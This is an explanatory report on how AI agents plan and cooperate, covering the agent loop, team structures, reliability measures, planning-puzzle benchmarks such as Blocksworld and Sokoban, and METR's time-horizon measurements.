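# Planning and teamwork in AI agents, and whether they improve with general ability

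## How AI agents plan and work together

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result and continues until it finishes the task. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the tools, manages the agent's memory and passes messages between agents when several work together. Planning here means working out a sequence of steps towards a goal, either in advance or along the way. A team is two or more agents that share information while they work on one task. A very large team, usually made up of copies of one model, is called a swarm.

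Researchers and companies disagree about where skill at planning and teamwork comes from. These skills may improve with a model's general ability, meaning the factor common to its scores on many unrelated tests. If so, each stronger model will plan and cooperate better without anyone working on those skills specifically. Otherwise, developers will have to train agents to plan and cooperate, or organise groups of agents so that the work requires less of either skill.

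### The agent loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the loop with an example in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use.

1. The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs them and sends back the output, which lists three failures.
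2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file that holds the tests. The harness returns the contents of both.
3. The model asks for an edit to auth.ts and then for another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a sentence to report the fix and asks for no tool, so the harness ends the loop.

The model can act on the computer only by writing a request in text, which the harness then carries out or blocks. The harness can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. A cap of two turns would have ended this job before the edit.

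The model also has no memory of its own from one turn to the next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness adds the result of every tool call to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the model's context window, which is the limit on how much text it can handle in one call. Before that happens, the harness compacts the record by replacing the full history with a shorter version, which can lose details. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a session may be lost, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts again with every request.

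### Four ways to make a plan

Nobody wrote a plan for the repair job. The simplest kind of plan exists only in the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Bolin shows that in Codex, the harness sends this reasoning back to the model with the tool call and its result, so an intention from one step is still available at the next. Such a plan is easy to make and can change after every result, but on a long task it ends up scattered through a growing record.

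A written task list puts the remaining steps in one place. Codex has a tool for updating such a list. In Claude Code, the model adds items as pending, marks each one as in progress when it starts the work and as completed when it succeeds, and deletes those it no longer needs. Anthropic now supplies its task-list tools by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones keep track of multi-step work without a list. This suggests that at least one planning aid has become less necessary as models have improved, although it is a product decision and not an experiment.

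Both methods follow a single line of steps. In tree search, an agent instead tries several branches. It proposes a few possible next steps, scores where each one leads, continues from the promising ones and drops the rest. This uses more computation and requires some way to judge an unfinished attempt. The agent must also be able to return to an earlier point. That is easy in a puzzle, and Claude Code lets a user copy a session and take the copy in a different direction, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

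In the remaining method, the model writes a formal description of the problem, and a conventional program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. For a van that delivers parcels, the model would list the places and parcels, the starting position, the goal, and the rules for each action. The rule for loading, for example, would say that the van and the parcel must be in the same place, and that afterwards the parcel is in the van. A sound planner returns only plans that obey the description, so the main risk is that the description is wrong. If the model omits the rule that the van holds one parcel at a time, the planner could return a plan that loads several at once. The method also needs rules that someone can write down in advance. It would not have helped much with auth.ts, where the agent had to read the file before it could tell what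 needed changing.

### Team structures and what passes between agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts teams by who can communicate with whom. Independent copies work alone while a program collects their outputs, so they are a team only in a loose sense. In a team with a lead agent, the lead divides the work among helpers and merges the results, and the helpers do not talk to one another. A peer team has no leader, and any member can communicate with any other. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also allows some messages between helpers.

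Agents exchange the least information when a lead agent uses helpers. A helper in Claude Code works in its own context window and normally returns only its final response, so the lead can treat it much like another tool that takes in text and returns text. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents handle this well but struggle to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

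Agents working as peers need more channels of communication. According to Anthropic, teammates in Claude Code message each other directly and can share a task list. Agents that write software together also communicate through the files, where one agent's edits can clash with another's. Harnesses can reduce these clashes by giving each agent a separate copy of the files, but the copies must be merged later. Another common channel is a forum. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own workspace and let all members of a team post and read notes at any time. The agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored, and within the first hour they were labelling their posts with short tags such as WIN and FAIL.

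Teams of agents have two practical advantages. They save room in the lead agent's context window, because a helper can read fifty long files and send back only a paragraph. They also save time, because several helpers can read different documents at once. How much a team gains depends on the task. Repairing auth.ts, for example, can hardly be divided among agents, because each step needs the result of the one before.

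Using a team of agents to save context has a drawback, which Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps its whole history in one record, but the members of a team have to condense what they have learned into messages, and a helper may leave out a detail that the lead agent needs.

### Best-of-N and matched budgets

Ten agents can get a better result than one simply because they do more work. To find out whether teamwork itself helps, researchers compare the team with the same agents working separately. The usual baseline is best-of-N, where researchers run N agents that never communicate and keep the best result. Wang and colleagues illustrate its strength with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. A single run picked at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two scores 7.1 on average, and the best of all five scores 9. A team of five therefore has to score above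 9 to show that its teamwork helped.

Best-of-N depends on a verifier, a program that scores or checks each attempt. Software tests can do this for code, and proof checkers can do it for mathematics. Nothing comparable exists for a business plan or an essay, so choosing the best attempt is itself difficult.

A fair test also gives both sides the same amount of computation. In an Anthropic experiment, agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. A swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the swarm used 27 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and the separate agents used 6.5 million. The swarm could also search anywhere, whereas the separate agents were told to search only the core directories, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside those.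 Within the core directories, Anthropic judged the two methods about equal in tokens per flaw. The swarm's lead therefore came mostly from using more tokens and searching a wider area. The swarm was still useful, since both methods found only 12 of the same flaws.

Researchers measure budgets in different units. Kim and colleagues matched the total number of passes through the loop, so a single agent got more passes than each member of a team. Wang and colleagues mostly counted agent-hours, so two agents working for 6 hours count the same as one working for 12. They also compared costs in dollars, which can differ for the same number of agent-hours. A team of ten agents on a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, cost about as much as one or two agents on OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol.

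### Reliability as success on every repeat

The same agent can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. An average success rate doesn't show this, so reliability here means success on every repeat. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is about 43% (0.9^8).

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a standard measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. Researchers estimate it by running each task n times, counting the c successes, and computing C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it is the right one when a verifier can pick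 out a success. For a customer who wants a refund, pass^k matters more, because the customer gets only one attempt.

τ-bench itself consists of customer-service requests from simulated shoppers and airline passengers. On the shopping tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt and about 25% of the time on all eight. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the figure for eight would have been only 2%. The agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. For the same reason the 43% in the example above is not a law. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, and it would still score 90% after eight repeats. Reliability therefore needs its own measurement, with repeated runs of each task.

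*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5 and operating a desktop computer solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries, but only about 36% all ten times. One obvious possible cause is the randomness with which models pick their words. Removing it from three smaller models helped two and made the third worse. When the researchers also made that third model, a small Qwen, reuse one fixed plan on every run, it solved 22% of tasks three times out of three, the same as with no intervention. Clearer instructions helped more. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's rate for three out of three rose from 45% to 58%, so some of the apparent unreliability came from vague requests.

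Agents' reliability has not kept pace with their general ability, at least up to mid-2026. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to small changes and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. However, a weak model can score well on their measure of consistent outcomes because an agent that fails a task every time gets the maximum score, whereas it would get zero on pass^k. On planning, they found that agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but took them in a different order.

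### Three meanings of the question

The claim that planning and teamwork "improve with general ability" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

Researchers can test many models to see whether general ability correlates with scores on planning and teamwork. Kim and colleagues tested nine, and average scores rose with a published index of ability for both single agents and teams. A rising team score is weak evidence of better teamwork, though, because each member may simply have become better at the work. The gap between a team and a single agent running the same model is more informative, and it can shrink while both scores rise.

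Another question is whether these skills appear in any sufficiently able model or developers have to train for them specifically. A correlation between ability and teamwork can't settle this, because if a company trained its newest and most able model on team tasks, the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. Better evidence comes from training one model to cooperate and comparing it with the version from before that training.

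Planning and teamwork may improve smoothly or in jumps as general ability rises. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and facts held by single members revealed the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. This looks like a jump, though the scoring may partly explain it. A group counted as right only if a majority voted for the right option, so a modest improvement in each member can change the result in many groups. With only a few models, it is also hard to tell a jump from a steep but smooth improvement.

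Keeping these meanings apart removes some apparent contradictions. Anthropic reports that performance on this group decision "scales with model intelligence", but concludes in the same article that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". Both statements can be true if the first describes a correlation on a single test and the second means that greater ability alone is not enough for coordination.

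## Planning puzzles with a provably correct answer

Puzzles give the cleanest measurements of planning because a verifier can check every step of a proposed plan, and researchers can enlarge the same puzzle until a model fails.

### A three-block example

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is the list of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Under the standard test, given in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026), a plan is correct if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, with one file for the general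 rules (the domain) and another for the particular objects, starting state and goal.

The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of errors in long chains of reasoning, reproduces the rules given to models. The hand holds one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put down the block it holds, stack that block on another, or unstack a block from another. It can only lift or stack onto a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it.

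Suppose that block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The fifth step is impossible without the first, because A wouldn't be clear. The order of the goals matters too. A solver that puts A on B as soon as it can has to take A off again to move B, and needs ten actions in all. Stacking B on C first, while C is still on A, also takes ten.

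### Renamed actions and the early failures

Blocksworld has appeared in textbooks for decades, so a model might produce a correct plan by recalling similar text. Researchers test for this by changing the names in the puzzle. In Mystery Blocksworld, one of the test problems in *AlgoPilot* (2026), the actions have names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", and the model has to work out what each one does from its preconditions and effects. Apart from the names, the states and valid plans are unchanged. A conventional planner ignores what the names mean, so it does equally well on both versions. A model that plans from the rules alone should do so too.

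A lower score on the renamed version shows that the model was relying on familiar words, though it may have used them to understand the rules rather than to recall a solution. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40% with every name replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed and impossible actions.

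Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made the early case against planning by language models, and renaming was central to it. In 2023 the group released PlanBench, a set of planning tests that includes Blocksworld and its renamed Mystery version. Models often wrote plausible plans that failed when a program checked them, especially after renaming. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 34% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and none of the Mystery ones. In a 2024 paper whose title begins "LLMs can't plan", Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models should propose plans and outside programs should check them, returning any errors so the model can try again. The group had also found that results got worse when models criticized their own plans and improved when a sound outside checker was used.

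Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, weakened this case. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, did much better than its predecessors but remained unreliable on larger and renamed problems. It also recognised only 27% of the Blocksworld problems that had no solution, according to the history in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' paper.

### Frontier models against conventional planners

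PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks, and none needs more than 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models could not have seen them in training.

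Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. It received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A validation program then checked its plan. The conventional planners were LAMA, a common baseline in this research, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. They had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Any valid plan counted, however long. In the table, the numbers in brackets are scores on the renamed versions, in which random strings replaced every name.

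| Domain (largest problem) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (477 blocks) | 28 | 29 | 21 (12) | 34 (31) |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches (284 children) | 18 | 23 | 38 (33) | 44 (40) |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern (899 tiles) | 10 | 21 | 10 (3) | 25 (18) |
| Miconic: run a lift (470 passengers) | 45 | 45 | 35 (28) | 36 (35) |
| Rovers: collect samples and images (29 rovers) | 34 | 31 | 14 (10) | 16 (15) |
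| Sokoban: push boxes onto goals (78 boxes) | 21 | 22 | 15 (7) | 15 (14) |
| Spanner: collect tools, tighten nuts (474 spanners) | 15 | 30 | 45 (38) | 45 (44) |
| Transport: deliver packages (49 vehicles) | 33 | 33 | 27 (21) | 30 (34) |
| **Total out of 360** | **204** | **234** | **205 (152)** | **245 (231)** |

DecStar solved 227. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners on the ordinary versions and came within three problems of the best planner on the renamed ones. Because there was only one attempt per problem, leads this small could disappear in a second run.

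The change between model generations is much too large for that explanation. GPT-3.5 solved no problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary problems and no renamed ones, and GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary problems and 152 renamed ones. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement probably comes from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. If so, planning improved with a broad kind of training, although their data can't separate the effect of that training from the effects of other changes between the two models.

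Renaming also hurts stronger models less. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems after renaming, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it consistently recognised renamed Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. This recognition does not seem to explain its small drop, because it solved seven fewer problems across the domains it recognised and seven fewer across the others.

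The models did best where a solution repeats one pattern, as in Spanner and Childsnack, and fell far behind in Rovers. They also cost much more to run. The planners typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, while a model needs a cluster of specialised chips. A model's answer also isn't guaranteed to be valid.

### Whether the plans are as short as possible

A valid plan can still be wasteful. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether a model can find the shortest plan. They designed Blocksworld problems in which certain goal blocks, buried in separate towers, have to form a new tower. Every block on top of a goal block costs two actions, unstack and put down. Every goal block after the first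 costs two more, pick up and stack. The length of the shortest plan is therefore

C = 2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1).

In one of the easier problems, 50 blocks stand in six towers and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks sit above block 3 and three sit above block 16. The shortest plan moves those ten blocks out of the way and then moves block 3. Each move takes two actions, so the plan has 22 actions.

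The researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro on four sets of problems of increasing size. In the last set, each tower held two goal blocks that had to go into the new tower at different times, so this set required a different formula.

| What grows | Problems | Valid plans by Gemini 3 Pro | Of these, shortest possible | Solved by LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower height, with one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
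| Number of goal blocks, one per tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Number of towers, with two goal blocks each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

According to the paper's abstract, such models track the shortest possible plan length with "near-perfect precision". This fairly describes the valid plans in two of the four sets, but Gemini produced valid plans for only 61 of the 174 problems. Its answers to very large problems could be far off, including a 16-step answer to a problem whose shortest plan had 1,614 steps.

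LAMA's low scores are partly due to the time limit, which was 60 seconds here and 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' study. The first three sets can also be solved by uncovering each goal block independently and then stacking them, so a short program written for the purpose would solve every puzzle in them. Gemini found this method without being told it, but that doesn't show that it searches better than a planner in general. When two goal blocks shared a tower, most of Gemini's valid plans were roughly 20–45% longer than necessary.

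Bohnet and colleagues also disguised the problems as operations on an abstract graph. In the set where everything grows together, Gemini solved 14 of 33 problems in this form. Those included six large problems it had failed as Blocksworld, but it also failed eight it had solved as Blocksworld. Its success on any single large problem therefore seems to depend partly on chance. In successful runs, it wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length, which suggests it works through the moves one by one.

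### Sokoban and moves that can't be undone

Sokoban, unlike Blocksworld, has moves that can't be undone. A player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on puzzles that are straight corridors, 5 to 100 squares long, with one box between the player and the goal. The solution is to move in one direction the right number of times, yet DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b became unreliable once it needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. The paper attributes this to counting errors. If a model has a small chance p of losing its place at each square, it gets through a corridor of n squares with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 2%, that is 82% for 10 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100.

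Monti and colleagues suspected a limit in these models' architecture. Other models' results on the same corridors count against this. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested corridor lengths of 90 to 100, where GPT-5-mini had averaged about 13%. GPT-5 solved 34% and Gemini 3 Flash 76%. Monti and colleagues also warn that success or failure in a corridor may not carry over to richer problems.

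The newest results come from real Sokoban levels with one to three boxes. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 225 of them, shown as images and as text. When the models read the levels as text and had to write the whole plan at once, GPT-6.1 solved 66% and Gemini 80%. GPT-6.1's rate fell from 77% with one box to 53% with three. When the models instead made at most three moves at a time and then saw the new board, GPT-6.1 solved 85% and Gemini 84%.

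Both models could apply the rules to a single move, predicting its outcome correctly at least 98% of the time. But of the 140 step-by-step games they failed across both formats, 131 ended in a push that made the level unsolvable. Feedback after every few moves helps an agent that has lost track of the board, but it doesn't help once a box is stuck.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach planning. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on a solver's solutions to 8,000 levels. Its step-by-step success with text then fell from 32% to 19%, and it walked into more dead ends. Copying correct plans did not teach this model to plan, although rewarding it for solving levels might have worked differently. Training only the part of the model that reads images, on board-reading exercises, raised its success with images from 6% to 20%.

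### Handing the search to a planner

La Malfa and colleagues' system leaves the search to a conventional planner. A lead model turns a request in ordinary language into PDDL files and runs the planner. The lead model then reads the error logs and chooses a specialised helper to repair the files, for instance by fixing their syntax or restoring a missing constraint. After at most four rounds, another model call translates the plan back into ordinary language.

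The researchers compared each model alone with the same model in this system. The table gives success rates on PlanBench problems and on Google's Natural Plan, a set of scheduling and travel tasks. They used 50 problems per task and three runs.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
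| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Calendar scheduling | 83% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| Meeting planning | 85% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| Trip planning | 5% | 3% | 98% | 98% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the puzzles but made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was already doing well without it. GPT-5.4's scores without the planner are surprisingly low for a successor to GPT-5, which had solved 152 of Corrêa and colleagues' renamed problems, many of them much larger. Differences in settings or scoring may explain this. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched the reference answer, and when it judged the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rates varied by up to 12 percentage points. The reference answers for trip planning also count a travel day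 towards the stay in both cities, an unusual convention that La Malfa and colleagues found GPT-5 did not follow.

As expected, the weak point is the description that the model writes for the planner. Monti and colleagues connected GPT-5-mini to a planner for the corridor puzzles and saw only modest gains. Only seven of 320 runs produced a syntax error. Most failures came from a well-formed description of the wrong corridor, so the model was making its counting mistakes in the PDDL instead of in the plan. Going through PDDL can even lower the success rate. On the longest corridors, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% with La Malfa and colleagues' system.

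Such systems have mostly handled small textbook problems and struggle with large numbers of objects, according to *TESS* (2026). They can also be expensive, because the usual design calls a frontier model at every round of repair and each round adds to the cost (*Training the Orchestrator*, 2026).

EvoPlan uses a simpler combination for problems that already have a PDDL description. The open model gpt-oss-120b proposes a plan, conventional software checks it, and the model repairs the errors. This loop solved every ordinary Blocksworld problem and 77% of the Mystery ones. Kambhampati's group had recommended this division of labour because models couldn't plan alone. The approach still works, although that reason no longer holds for the strongest models.

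### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planning is one skill, as the results so far treat it. The study used ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 open-ended questions about planning, 130 of each of eight kinds. The questions cover, for example, which actions are possible now, what a state looks like after an action, whether a plan works, and what can never be reached.

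The test covered eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, under up to three conditions. The models answered immediately in the direct condition and reasoned step by step first in the chain-of-thought condition. In the scratchpad condition, they worked as agents with four files, where they recorded states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers.

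The researchers then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, a test-taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty thus has a 50% chance. Huang and colleagues compared this with versions that have two to four abilities. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from two abilities whose probabilities multiply:

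p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Under this formula, a 90% chance of success on one part and a 10% chance on the other give only a 9% chance overall, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A version that allowed such compensation did barely better than one with a single ability. Even so, using two abilities instead of one raised accuracy on held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%.

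The researchers call the first ability operational reasoning. It covers which actions are possible, what they change and whether a given plan is valid. In the three-block example, a solver needs it to notice that the hand can't lift A while C is on top. The second ability, structural enumeration, involves considering the whole space of possible states to work out which can be reached and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. In the example, every successful plan must clear A at some point.

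Operational reasoning improved with model size and with step-by-step reasoning, but structural enumeration hardly changed. In the Qwen family, the estimated effect of size was 4.34 on operational reasoning and 0.07 on structural enumeration. Seven of the eight models that could use the scratchpad were no more accurate overall with it than with chain-of-thought.

Huang and colleagues checked their interpretation by doing the enumeration for the model. On questions about reachable states, Qwen3.5-27B scored 57% with ordinary reasoning and 70% when given a complete and correct list. It scored only 35% when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the program misrepresented the problem, which was also the main error of the models that wrote PDDL. Across all eight kinds of question, its program produced a correct list for 325 items, and the model answered all of them correctly.

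The study included no frontier models, so it can't settle whether they have the same weakness. GPT-4o, an older leading model, had a similar one. *ACPBench* (2024), the test's multiple-choice predecessor, reports that on problems from five unfamiliar domains, GPT-4o scored 88% at identifying which actions are possible now and 42.5% at identifying which could ever become possible. More recent models solve large problems in full, so either their structural ability has grown or many puzzles require little of it. The Sokoban results fit the second explanation, since GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted single moves almost perfectly but still made pushes that put the goal out of reach.

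### From puzzles to open-ended work

A planning puzzle gives an agent the complete rules, the full starting state and the exact result of each action. In real work, an agent often has to discover all of these, so a high puzzle score could overstate how well it will plan.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured one part of this gap by giving the same problems in two forms. In the offline form, a model read a description and wrote a complete plan. In the online form, an agent used tools to inspect or change the state, and one impossible action ended the attempt. The online form was in principle no harder, because the agent could have gathered the description and written the full plan before acting. Yet the best offline setup solved 78% of the solvable problems, while the best online setup solved only 40%. Agents usually acted without checking the state, and most failures were impossible actions.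 In both forms, the models recognised unsolvable problems less than 10% of the time.

The four models in that study, which included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, were old by late 2026. GPT-6.1 did better at Sokoban when it acted in stages, though it saw the new board automatically and could continue after an illegal move. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also found that, on these problems, results varied more between models than between the six prompting methods and three agent designs they tried.

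Scores can also differ between types of planning. GPT-5.4 solved only 7% of the logistics puzzles with misleading names but 83% of the calendar tasks, which involve finding times when people are free. La Malfa and colleagues argue that such scheduling mainly requires satisfying constraints, whereas the puzzles require long sequences of actions that depend on each other. A planner raised the puzzle score to 100% but added almost nothing to the calendar score.

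There is only indirect evidence on whether planning puzzles predict agents' success at longer practical jobs, such as repairing software. *PACE* (2026) argues that cheap tests should be able to predict this success, because the jobs draw on planning, coding and checking skills that simpler tests already measure. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and code and their scores as agents in software and customer service. It didn't include planning puzzles in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether they would predict agents' scores better or worse than the general tests.

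## Long tasks and a simulated business

The usual measure of how well agents handle longer practical jobs is the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Most of METR's tasks for it come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

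### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts don't raise much. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

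A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

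METR wants its long tasks to be hard to split into short ones, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent doing such a task has to keep revising its plan, but it also has to know the subject and write correct code. A time horizon combines all of these abilities in one number.

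In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. METR needed harder tasks because only 31 of the 228 in its January 2026 set took people eight hours or more, and it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

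The speed of progress is better established than the current time horizon. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the error on its past estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 13 and 54 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

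Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor visual perception. METR's software tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse on messier tasks. The people whose completion times METR used to measure task length also had no background knowledge of each task, much like a new employee, so someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

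METR has started to test models on work that a program can't score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on these tasks too, but remain weaker at them than at tasks a program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

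### The constant-failure-rate model

A 50% chance of success is too low for most practical purposes, so it would help to be able to work out an agent's chances on shorter tasks from its horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple way to do this. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a human would need. A task is then a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, much like the Sokoban corridors in which a model could lose count at every square. If h is the agent's horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

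P(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

The horizon h works like a half-life, since each additional h hours of work halves the chance of success. With h = 27 hours, the agent has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour of human work. It completes an 8-hour task with probability 0.5^(8/27), or about 81%.

The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can do at a chosen reliability. At 80%, the length is h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h, which is about 8.7 hours. At 99%, it is about 23 minutes. So an agent that can sometimes finish three days of work might be dependable only on very short jobs.

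The formula fitted METR's early data reasonably well, but later analysis counts against a constant rate. Hamilton (2026) applied the Weibull distribution, which medical researchers use to model survival when the risk of death changes over time. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

P(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for the human professionals. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). The table applies the three values of k to a worker with a 27-hour horizon.

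| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human professional (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 91% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 81% | 72% | 64% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 100 hours | 8% | 22% | 32% |

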